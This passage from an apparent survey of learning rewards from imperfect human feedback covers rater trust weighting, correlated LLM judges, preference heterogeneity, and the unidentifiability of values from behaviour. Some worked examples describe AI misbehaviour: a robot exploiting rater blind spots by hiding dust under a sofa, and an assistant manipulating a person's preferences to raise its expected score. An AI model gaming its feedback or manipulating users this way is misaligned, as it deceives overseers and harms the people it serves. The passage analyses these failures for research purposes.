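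The same calculation now gives 0.48 × 0.48/0.80 = 0.288 for the square of Ana's skill. Ana's estimated accuracy falls from 90 to about 77 percent, while Ben's and Cleo's rise from 80 to about 95 percent, because the method counts agreement from Ben and Cleo's shared errors as evidence of skill. These estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so nothing in the data suggests a problem.

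When Ben and Cleo agree with each other and disagree with Ana, the estimates imply a 99 percent chance that Ben and Cleo are right. But Ana is right and both of them are wrong on 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 percent of evenings, and the reverse is true on 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 percent. Ana is therefore right in 64 percent of these disagreements. A majority vote would make the same mistakes, but would not attach 99 percent confidence to them. The robot could exploit this error by sweeping dust under the sofa, much as a single fault can defeat a majority vote over observing states.

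A fourth rater would reveal that some of the raters share errors, but not which ones. Suppose Dan is right 80 percent of the time and errs independently. Comparing Ana with Ben and Dan gives Ana an accuracy of 90 percent, while comparing her with Ben and Cleo gives 77 percent. These estimates would match if all the raters erred independently. But the four would produce exactly the same patterns of agreement if Ben and Cleo were independent and 95 percent accurate, while Ana and Dan were 77 and 70 percent accurate and shared errors. The designers would still need some evenings with known answers to find out which raters share errors.

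### Learning whom to trust, ignore or reverse

The calculations above need raters to answer the same questions. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this by learning the raters' reliability together with the reward. They start from the Bradley–Terry model and give each rater k a trust value α_k, which can be negative:

P(k prefers a to b) = σ(α_k · (R(a) − R(b))).

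Here R is the reward predicted by a single neural network shared across all raters. The trust parameter α works like β in the Boltzmann rule, so a rater with α = 0 chooses at random. A rater with negative α tends to choose the worse clip, so the learner can reverse that rater's answers and use them. The shared network lets the learner compare raters who have never seen the same clips.

Training updates the reward and the trust values at the same time. A rater's trust value rises when their choices match the network's current ranking and falls when they contradict it. The method rescales the values so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1, and further reduces the influence of raters whose trust values are near zero.

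The sign ambiguity from the three-rater case also arises here. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed reward would learn to do the opposite of the task. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting training with the same trust in every rater and a network that predicts a reward of zero for everything. The first update therefore fits everyone's choices with equal weight, so the larger group determines its direction. Later updates increase the trust in raters who agree with that direction.

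They tested this with simulated raters. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction over 200 runs, compared with runs that started from large random rewards.

| Raters | Starting from zero | Starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, starting from zero worked in about 99 percent of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. It failed when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones. Hosseini and colleagues say that large random rewards push training in an arbitrary direction. That would explain a success rate of about half, but not rates of 18 or 36 percent.

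They then trained simulated robots on four tasks: sweeping an object into a target, opening a door, running and walking. In the first three tasks, three of the four raters were reliable and the fourth was either reversed or random. Each rater compared different clips. With a reversed rater, the robot trained with signed trust succeeded at sweeping about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all raters alike, stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half the success rate of signed trust. When the fourth rater was random, every method learned something and the differences between methods were smaller.

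A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. On the walking task, with two reliable raters, two random ones and 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 when a fifth rater was reversed and 263 when the fifth was random. With more comparisons, the difference disappeared. On the same task, Hosseini and colleagues also tried a version of Dawid and Skene's approach, which assumes that each rater has a fixed probability of reporting the better clip. With the reversed fifth rater, its score levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for signed trust.

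These tests favor the method. PEBBLE and RIME weren't designed for a rater who consistently reverses their answers, and few real people do that. The method gave little weight to a simulated rater who reversed only some of their answers, which is sensible but recovers less information. None of the simulated raters shared a blind spot. If three of four real raters preferred longer answers regardless of quality, the method would probably treat those three as reliable and the fourth as unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues also acknowledge that one number per rater can't describe someone who is reliable about some things and not others.

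### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often replace human raters with a panel of language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

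If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ between pairs, the panel carries about as much information as

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. A correlation of 0 gives k judges' worth, and a correlation of 1 gives one. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

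The majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, although independent errors would have led to fewer than one such question on average. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent, slightly below the majority vote. On another reasoning task it scored 89.5 percent, slightly above the majority vote's 88.7 percent.

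Some questions were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority. But Kohli found almost the same result, 1.99 independent votes, on a benchmark where the judges compared two responses and one was definitely better. Using models from different companies didn't help much, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more similar.

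More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares ten judges based on five small open-weight models with three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The three leading models had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4, though they were far more accurate. On the same 400 comparisons, the majority vote of the three was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ten. The number of independent votes therefore reflects how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is.

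Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain part of the higher correlation. If 4 percent of the labels were wrong, judges who were really 96 percent accurate and erred independently would score about 92 percent, which is what the leading models averaged. Their errors would also appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because they would all disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but wrong labels matter more for judges who make few mistakes of their own.

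Ignoring shared errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more conclusive than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 comparisons from one category of the benchmark. In 28 percent of the samples, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each comparison once did not.

They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which judges share errors and to choose a voting method. In their tests on eight factual-accuracy datasets, with 100 human-labelled examples from each, the procedure chose plain majority voting every time. Gupta and Joshi report that voting methods designed for correlated judges helped in one study and made little difference in another, and that neither study tested the methods in reinforcement learning.

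### Raters who want different things

All these methods treat a rater who disagrees as mistaken. That assumption holds by design in Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, where every rater judges the same true reward, but real raters may disagree because they want different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant benefit greatly from hearing about it. A designer who applied signed trust to these users could end up giving the low-income students negative trust, so that each of their requests for information about the grant would count as a reason to leave it out.

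Ordinary preference learning also does badly here. Suppose leaving the grant out is worth 1 point to 80 percent of users, while including it is worth 20 points to the rest. Including it is better by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so leaving it out gets the higher learned reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of options is compared equally often, the learned reward ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking depends on how many people prefer an option but not on how much they care, and raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

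Designers need to know what caused a disagreement before deciding what to do about it, but the usual data may not show the cause. Suppose half of a robot's users say they want it to vacuum in the morning and half say the evening. They may be answering carelessly, they may belong to two groups with firm preferences, or they may not care but have no way to say so. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous choices between two options can't distinguish between these explanations.

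Asking the same people again helps distinguish firm preferences from random answers. If the users have firm preferences, two different users disagree half the time, but the same user always gives the same answer. If they answer at random, a user's two answers differ as often as two different users' answers do, half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two disagreement rates measures lasting disagreement. Users who don't care would still look like careless ones, so the designers also need to offer a "no preference" button. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given what that person wants. Someone who remembers a random first answer and repeats it would appear to have a firm preference. The researchers tested their method only on simulated data.

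Identifying groups of raters is harder still. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study raters who belong to unknown types. Comparisons of two options generally can't identify these types. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, identifying them requires rankings of at least three options.

For example, the residents of two apartment buildings might choose when a shared robot cleans. In the first building, half the residents rank morning above noon above evening, and the other half rank them in reverse. In the second, half rank morning above evening above noon, and the other half rank them in reverse. The best compromise is noon in the first building and evening in the second, because those are everyone's second choices. Full rankings would show this difference, but two-way comparisons would not,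 because every one of them splits 50–50 in both buildings.

Knowing which answers came from the same person would help too. Everyone who prefers morning to noon also prefers noon to evening in the first building, but evening to noon in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of standard methods can't use anonymous comparisons to estimate how much preferences vary between people, but that two comparisons from each person are enough.

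When the data doesn't identify the raters, designers can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as a rater's income or the instructions they received. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of just one. A wide range suggests that hidden context is affecting the answers.

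They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method had no information about which instructions applied to which comparison, but it detected the hidden context and was uncertain about responses where the two aims conflicted. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training) work by setting these aims against each other. When the researchers penalised responses whose scores varied widely, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often.

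The method doesn't identify the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues define it to include random mistakes as well as differences in what people want, and both can widen the range. Random mistakes average out with more ratings, but firm disagreements remain, so designers have to choose whose preferences to follow or give different users different behaviour.

### Retreating to uncertainty when sources conflict

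Two sources of feedback can conflict even when they concern the same person. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Learning from her statements gives high confidence that she wants toast, while learning from her choices gives high confidence that she wants cake. At least one of the two feedback models must be misspecified. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

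Combining the two sources with Bayes' rule can make the learner more confident, but in a value that is extremely unlikely according to either source. Suppose one source estimates the value of cake at 0 and the other at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the combined estimate is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead treat the conflict as a sign of misspecification and make the learner less certain. They consider an agent that must act before it knows exactly what someone wants but can learn more later. They describe each reward as a list of weights on features, such as the number of cakes, and propose four requirements for the combined distribution.

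1. It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
2. It should include compromises. If one source says Alice wants the cheapest flight and the other says the fastest, she may want something in between.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too. Otherwise the agent would be too uncertain to do anything useful.
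4. It should give the behaviours favoured by the two sources about equal weight, even if one source uses larger numbers.

The first and third requirements can conflict because allowing for more kinds of error leaves the agent less confident in what both sources agree on.

Their main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates one agent pursuing each source's reward, mixes the agents' behaviour in random proportions, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this many times produces the distribution. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward, on average, as following the worse of the two sources. MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose rewards take some weights from each source. It meets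 the first three requirements, but the third only in a weak form.

They tested both methods in a small simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any of these steps. It avoids actions that would stop it from satisfying a reward it still considers possible. The table compares the two methods with adding the rewards together.

| Method | One source strongly favours cake, the other toast, and both mildly favour pasta | Both sources favour cake | One source favours toast, the other favours cake less strongly |
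|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the rewards | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake | Makes toast |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake | Often makes dough and waits, sometimes does nothing |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake | Similar to MIRD, but makes toast more often |

In the first test, the right choice depends on how the sources went wrong. If Alice wants either cake or toast, making dough is useful progress. If each source overestimated its favourite food, she may want pasta, and the agent should keep the flour. MIRD and MIRD-IF therefore still make an assumption about the errors, though a weaker one than trusting either source completely.

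The kitchen is also far simpler than a real task. The researchers knew all the relevant features and exactly what each action would do, and they note that running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could take too much computation on a larger problem. The method also becomes cautious only when the sources disagree. If Alice's friends are there both when she says what she wants and when she orders, she may say she wants toast and then order it to impress them. The two sources would agree, and the agent would confidently make toast even if she wanted cake.

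## Learning how to interpret feedback instead of fixing it in advance

In the cases so far, designers chose the form of the feedback model and left at most a few numbers, such as β or a rater's accuracy, for the learner to estimate. They could instead have the learner work out from data how a person's behaviour relates to what the person wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine this relationship.

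One model of a person has two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If the person follows the policy π, then p(R) = π. The learner sees only π and has to work out both p and R. The optimality and Boltzmann models avoid this problem by fixing p in advance.

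### Three explanations for a cup of tea

Suppose a person can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. The table gives three explanations.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

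All three predict tea every morning, so another thousand mornings would not favour any of them. To see what a Bayesian robot would conclude, leave out the third explanation. The robot starts out treating a taste for tea and a taste for coffee as equally likely, and gives a probability of q to the person being rational and 1 − q to the person being perverse. After it sees the person take tea, the probability that they prefer tea is

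0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

It stays at q from then on. The robot's conclusion about the person's taste is simply its initial assumption about their rationality.

Watching the person in new situations doesn't help either. The first explanation extends to any behaviour if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the other two extend in the same way. The ambiguity remains even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Every reward function fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. If the learner acts on its guess, the theorem about corrupted rewards applies, so its worst-case regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

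### Why simplicity doesn't help

Learners usually get around theorems like this by preferring simple explanations, but that preference does not rule out the seemingly strange explanation that a person drinks something they hate every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that the explanations in the table are among the simplest that fit.

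1. Running a planner on a reward produces the person's behaviour, and the instruction to do this is short. No planner and reward that fit can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given a program for the behaviour, a few more lines produce each explanation in the table. For the first, one line gives a point for whatever the person would do, and another picks the action with the most points.
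3. All three are therefore only a few lines longer than the simplest explanation, at most.

An accurate account of the person would probably be longer, because it has to reproduce the same behaviour and also state which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. If it took 1,000 more bits than the explanations in the table, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would make the accurate account 2^1000 times less likely.

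Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to believe that the accurate account is longer, though they haven't proved it. One reason is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each kind of good, because it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds. The person's behaviour doesn't settle these disagreements, so an account that resolves them must contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

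A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the accurate reward and have the accurate planner reverse it back before it starts, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. A preference for simpler programs therefore hardly distinguishes what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the accurate account is the single character 0 and every alternative is enormously long. The results therefore apply only to what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable languages, where steps such as running a planner on a reward or reversing a sign add at most a small constant c to the length. They argue that ordinary programming languages meet this condition. Designers could avoid the theorem by choosing an unreasonable language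 that favours the accurate account only if they already knew what that account was.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't rule out the planner that always takes tea, because it runs about as fast as any program that produces the behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three explanations in the table, but a learner could still use one of them in half of all situations and another in the other half.

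### Supplying the missing assumption

The result seems to conflict with everyday experience because, as Armstrong acknowledges in *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, people usually find it obvious what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner needs some of them too, because it can't deduce them from observation.

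In another post, *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong argues that no simple definition can separate a bias from a preference without relying on human judgement. For example, the office worker who walks to the nearest vending machine may be too short-sighted to go to the canteen, or may just hate walking. A programmer who "corrects" the robot's reading of this behaviour is often adding their own opinion about which explanation is right.

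Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help a learner infer what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her action fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation. Her reasoning would show which is right, but a learner that inspected her brain would need to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob, and this is again a question of interpretation.

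A wrong interpretation is more dangerous if the learner can influence the person. Suppose that if an assistant leaves someone alone, they get 50 points by their own standards. If it manipulates them into wanting something very easy to obtain, they get 100 points by their new standards and 49.5 by their old ones. The assistant is 98 percent sure that the old standards are still the right ones, but it gives a 2 percent probability to the idea that people always rationally pursue what they want, even after manipulation, which would make the new standards the right ones. The expected score from manipulation is then 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 49.5 = 50.5 points, so the assistant manipulates the person. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that if the person isn't fully rational to begin with, an assistant that is certain of their true reward gains by taking over their decisions.

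### Learning a demonstrator's biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few normative assumptions as possible. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A learner that allows only for random noise can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

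Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This lets the learner combine evidence about the planner from many tasks, but the assumption isn't enough on its own, because a person who always pursues the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. The two versions of the method therefore each add a different assumption.

- **Known rewards:** the designers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. The learner uses these tasks to learn the planner, then uses the planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks.
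- **Near-optimality:** the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains its planner to imitate a simulated optimal person, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

The first version excludes perverse planners because they would fail to predict behaviour in the tasks with known rewards. The second doesn't exclude them, but starts the search far from them.

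The planner is a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and outputs the probability of each move. Its structure imitates value iteration, a standard method that computes the long-run value of each position from the values of its neighbours. The network is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change to any input or internal setting would change the predicted moves. The learner can therefore adjust the settings to learn how someone plans, or hold them fixed and adjust the rewards until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

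The tests used simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares, where a move sometimes slipped sideways. Seven squares in each grid had positive or negative rewards. Besides an optimal person, Shah and colleagues simulated five biased ones:

- a naive hyperbolic discounter, who sets out for a large reward but gives in to a smaller one on the way
- a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, who foresees this and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid the temptation
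- a myopic person, who plans only a few steps ahead
- an overconfident person, who underestimates the chance of slipping
- an underconfident person, who overestimates it

They also added a version of each of the six with random noise, which made twelve in total. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, it had access to the rewards for 7,000 of them.

For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either an optimal person or a Boltzmann one and then left it unchanged. They also tried an exact planning algorithm that assumes the person is nearly optimal. The table shows the true reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the simulated people in each column.

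| How the learner models the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, fixed as optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, fixed as Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact algorithm, fixed as nearly optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

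The version that starts near optimality does about as well as whichever fixed network suits the person better. This is useful if designers don't know in advance how noisy people are, but it provides little evidence that the method learned specific biases. The version that uses known rewards provides more evidence. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, it earned almost 99 percent of the maximum, compared with about 75 percent for the fixed Boltzmann network.

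The drawback of using a network is clearest for people without noise. Learning their biases was no better than assuming they were optimal, while replacing the network with an exact algorithm raised the average by 9 points, even though that algorithm's assumption was wrong for five of the six. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the errors of an approximate planner. This holds only when the fixed assumption is roughly right, since the exact algorithm did far worse than both learned planners with noisy people.

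Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards earned 3 percent of the maximum at best, and some were worse than useless. But this version predicted people's moves better. In new grids with the same rewards and different walls, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal person's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact algorithm predicted only 26 percent, although its inferred reward earned 98 percent of the maximum. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because several moves are often equally good, but the results are what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A learner can fit behaviour very well with a wrong planner and a wrong reward that compensate for each other.

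Both versions would be harder to use with real people. Games whose designers set the rewards could provide thousands of demonstrations with known rewards, but people may plan differently in a game than at work. Shah and colleagues call the assumption that biases stay the same across tasks very strong. They expect better differentiable planners to make the approach more practical, and suggest combining learned planners with what psychologists know about human biases.

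### When the person is still learning

A person's planner can also change while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The system sees which films the user picks but not how much they enjoy each one, and it will misjudge their taste if it treats the early choices as informed.

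They consider two assumptions about how people learn. The first is that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The system can then simply assume that the person's most recent choice is best. If the person loses 40 points in total while learning, and no single choice can lose more than 1 point, the system's recommendations lose at most 41 points.

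But the system can't learn how the person values the other options. If someone watches a thriller every night from the start, they may dislike all other genres or enjoy them just as much. They lose nothing in either case, so both explanations satisfy the assumption. No method can tell the two cases apart, so any method's total error will grow at a constant rate in at least one of them. This matters if the service loses the rights to its thrillers and has to recommend something else.

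The second assumption is that the person's estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, and that they choose by the Boltzmann rule using their current estimates. We can then learn more from the choices, because the person keeps picking inferior options at rates that depend on those options' values. Suppose an experienced user with β = 1 picks thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. The difference in reward between thrillers and documentaries is then ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79.

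The system counts all the choices so far, including the uninformed ones. If the user picks at random for the first 100 evenings and then follows these rates for 900, the estimated gap is 1.54. After another 9,000 evenings it is 1.76. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the effect of early mistakes fades if the person learns fast enough, both in simple choices like these and in tasks where actions lead to new situations.

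This approach replaces the assumption that people choose well now with the assumption that they eventually will. Someone who settles into a bad habit violates that assumption in both versions. The Boltzmann version also requires the system to have the correct β and the person to eventually estimate every option's value accurately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't reflect people's limited ability to reason.

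### Uncertain and reinterpretable feedback

The learned planners above can change how a learner interprets behaviour, but the designers still fix the rule for learning them. *Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) proposes a research agenda for systems in which no such rule is fixed. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the everyday sense of what someone should do. The main example is language, which children learn to speak correctly although their teachers make mistakes, dictionaries contain misprints and nobody can state all the rules. No single source is completely reliable, so children have no gold standard to learn from.

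Demski distinguishes two ways for a system to handle imperfect feedback. It can treat feedback as uncertain, trusting it less than completely, or as reinterpretable, leaving its meaning open to later revision.

The difference matters when errors are systematic. Suppose a cleaning robot's owner has pressed thumbs-up on 100 evenings when the robot swept dust under the sofa. The robot treats each press as very weak evidence, assuming that a press is 1.2 times as likely if the owner approves of this as if they don't. Together, the 100 presses multiply the odds of approval by 1.2^100, or about 80 million. If the robot then learns that the owner never looks under the sofa, it should conclude that the presses weren't evidence about the dust there. The factor for each press becomes 1, so the combined factor is also 1. A robot can't make this correction if it can only make its feedback more or less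 certain in advance. In a follow-up post, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that systems will need reinterpretable feedback because people have systematic biases.

A Bayesian robot can reinterpret feedback to some extent. If its prior includes the possibility that the owner judges only the visible floor, evidence for this changes what the robot infers from every past press. Methods that estimate β or a rater's trustworthiness do the same with a single number. But the designers have to include each possible interpretation in the prior and decide how the robot will recognise evidence for it.

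This leads to a regress. Designers who can't write down what people want can have the system learn it from feedback. If they also can't write down how to interpret the feedback, the system can learn that too, perhaps from comments such as "I only looked from the doorway". But it then needs a rule for interpreting those comments, and another for learning that rule. Each step seems to help, but leaves the designers with a new rule to specify.

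Demski wants systems to learn at every level at once. People can give feedback on only a few levels, so what the system learns at one level has to help it learn at the others. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is a reasonable starting point at almost any level, but it isn't enough on its own.

### Recursive quantilisers

Demski sketches a system to show that this isn't obviously impossible. It is based on quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options instead of always taking the best. A quantiliser needs a way of valuing outputs, a source of probably safe outputs, and a number that determines how selective it is. If the number is 10 percent, it picks at random from the top tenth of those outputs.

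Demski wants the system to learn all three inputs, so other quantilisers produce them. Each of those quantilisers needs three inputs of its own, and so on. With ten levels, the system would start from 3^10 = 59,049 inputs. The construction avoids an endless series of levels as follows.

1. It combines everything into one kind of package, which contains a way of valuing outputs, a safe source, a selectivity number, and an output for the user, such as a plan or a piece of text.
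2. A quantiliser receives three packages. It takes the way of valuing from the first, the safe source from the second and the number from the third, and uses them to choose a new package.
3. The system looks for a stationary distribution, which is a mixture of packages that another round would not change. If three packages drawn from this mixture go into a quantiliser, the package that comes out follows the same mixture.
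4. Once the system has reached such a mixture, adding more levels makes no difference. The system draws one package and gives its output to the user.

There are many stationary distributions, and some are useless or harmful. The initial mixture of packages determines which distribution the system reaches, so the system assigns probabilities to different initial mixtures. When a person criticises a package, the system lowers the probability of every initial mixture that tends to produce it. A complaint about a single plan can therefore also count against the values and methods that led to it. This takes a great deal of computation, because the system may have to run a large tree of quantilisers many times to find out where one initial mixture leads.

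Demski says the construction doesn't provide reinterpretable feedback and considers this its most significant problem. When someone criticises a plan, a fixed rule converts the criticism into evidence about packages. The system may learn that the person tends to criticise plans they haven't read, but it still processes their next criticism in the same way.

The second problem is that a harmful package in the initial mixture, at the top of the tree, could select harmless-looking successors with subtle faults and then vanish before people gave feedback on it. Assigning probabilities directly to stationary distributions would help, but Demski doesn't know how to find these distributions without running code that might be harmful.

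Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and a co-author (2021) reviewed the agenda and doubt that any of its ways of ending the regress succeeds. Learning what people mean by their feedback restates the problem, because people would have to teach this through more feedback. If all levels are combined into one, it is unclear how the system would find out whether it had applied a shared principle correctly. A system that judges its own reasoning does end the regress, but its conclusions depend heavily on where it starts, and two such systems might never agree. The reviewers still value the agenda as a description of open problems.

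### Whether a fixed interpretation could be good enough

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learned biases, objected that Demski's requirements are stronger than necessary, because a fixed way of interpreting feedback doesn't have to capture everything people mean as long as it leads to good outcomes. For instance, if a system has learned a reasonable notion of being helpful, small errors in interpreting particular comments may not matter. Shah suspects that the Boltzmann rule has succeeded simply because it treats feedback as uncertain. Shah also doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels, because when they think abstractly they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

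Whether a fixed interpretation is good enough depends on the errors it leaves. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a checker that accepted some wrong answers at random did little harm, while one that accepted near misses caused learning to stop early. Shah's argument is convincing for random errors. For a fixed interpretation to handle exploitable errors, its designers would need to have noticed the problem. A system that could revise its interpretation might help if it received feedback that revealed the error.

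Shah was more persuaded by another of Demski's aims, which is to build a system that does as well as possible given the limits of human reasoning. If people could describe a better way of interpreting feedback, they could tell the system, which would adopt it. This requires the system to accept such corrections, which the recursive quantilisers don't fully do, but it doesn't require the interpretation to be perfect.

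### Treating feedback as a message

In John Wentworth's proposal, *Communication prior as alignment strategy*, the system starts by assuming that people choose their words to tell it something, so it tries to infer why they said one thing when they could have said another.

Suppose an owner wants a robot to fetch a red mug, a red plate or a blue plate, all equally likely. The owner can say only "the red one", "the plate" or "the blue one".

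| Message | Literal meaning | After one round of reasoning | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red one" | Red mug or red plate | Red mug or red plate | Red mug |
| "The plate" | Red plate or blue plate | Red plate | Red plate |
| "The blue one" | Blue plate | Blue plate | Blue plate |

In the first round, the robot reasons that an owner who wanted the blue plate would have said "the blue one", so "the plate" must mean the red plate. In the second, it reasons that an owner who wanted the red plate would have said "the plate", so "the red one" must mean the mug. A third round would change nothing. Wentworth's general formula for a meaning X and a message M is

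P(X | M) ∝ P(M is the best message for X) · P_literal(X | M),

where the best message is the one that makes the robot most confident of X. Many codes satisfy this formula, since any mapping that respects the literal meanings works if both sides know it. Starting from the literal meanings and repeating the calculation picks out one of them.

People don't reliably think this far ahead. If the owner says "the red one" and wants the red plate, the robot brings the mug and is certain it is right. A robot that took the words literally would have assigned both objects equal probability and could have asked which one the owner meant. Milli and Dragan found the same risk in robots that assume demonstrators are trying to teach. Wentworth therefore proposes replacing the ideal speaker in the formula with a rough model of how people choose what to say.

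The system could also treat its own source code, including this rough model, as a message from the programmers. If the code contained a small bug, the system might infer what the programmers had meant and correct the bug. Wentworth hopes that any starting point close enough to what people intend would lead the system to the right interpretation, but nobody has shown how close it must be. Wentworth also says the idea solves almost none of the core problems by itself, because designers still need a good enough model of people and a way to refer to what those people value.

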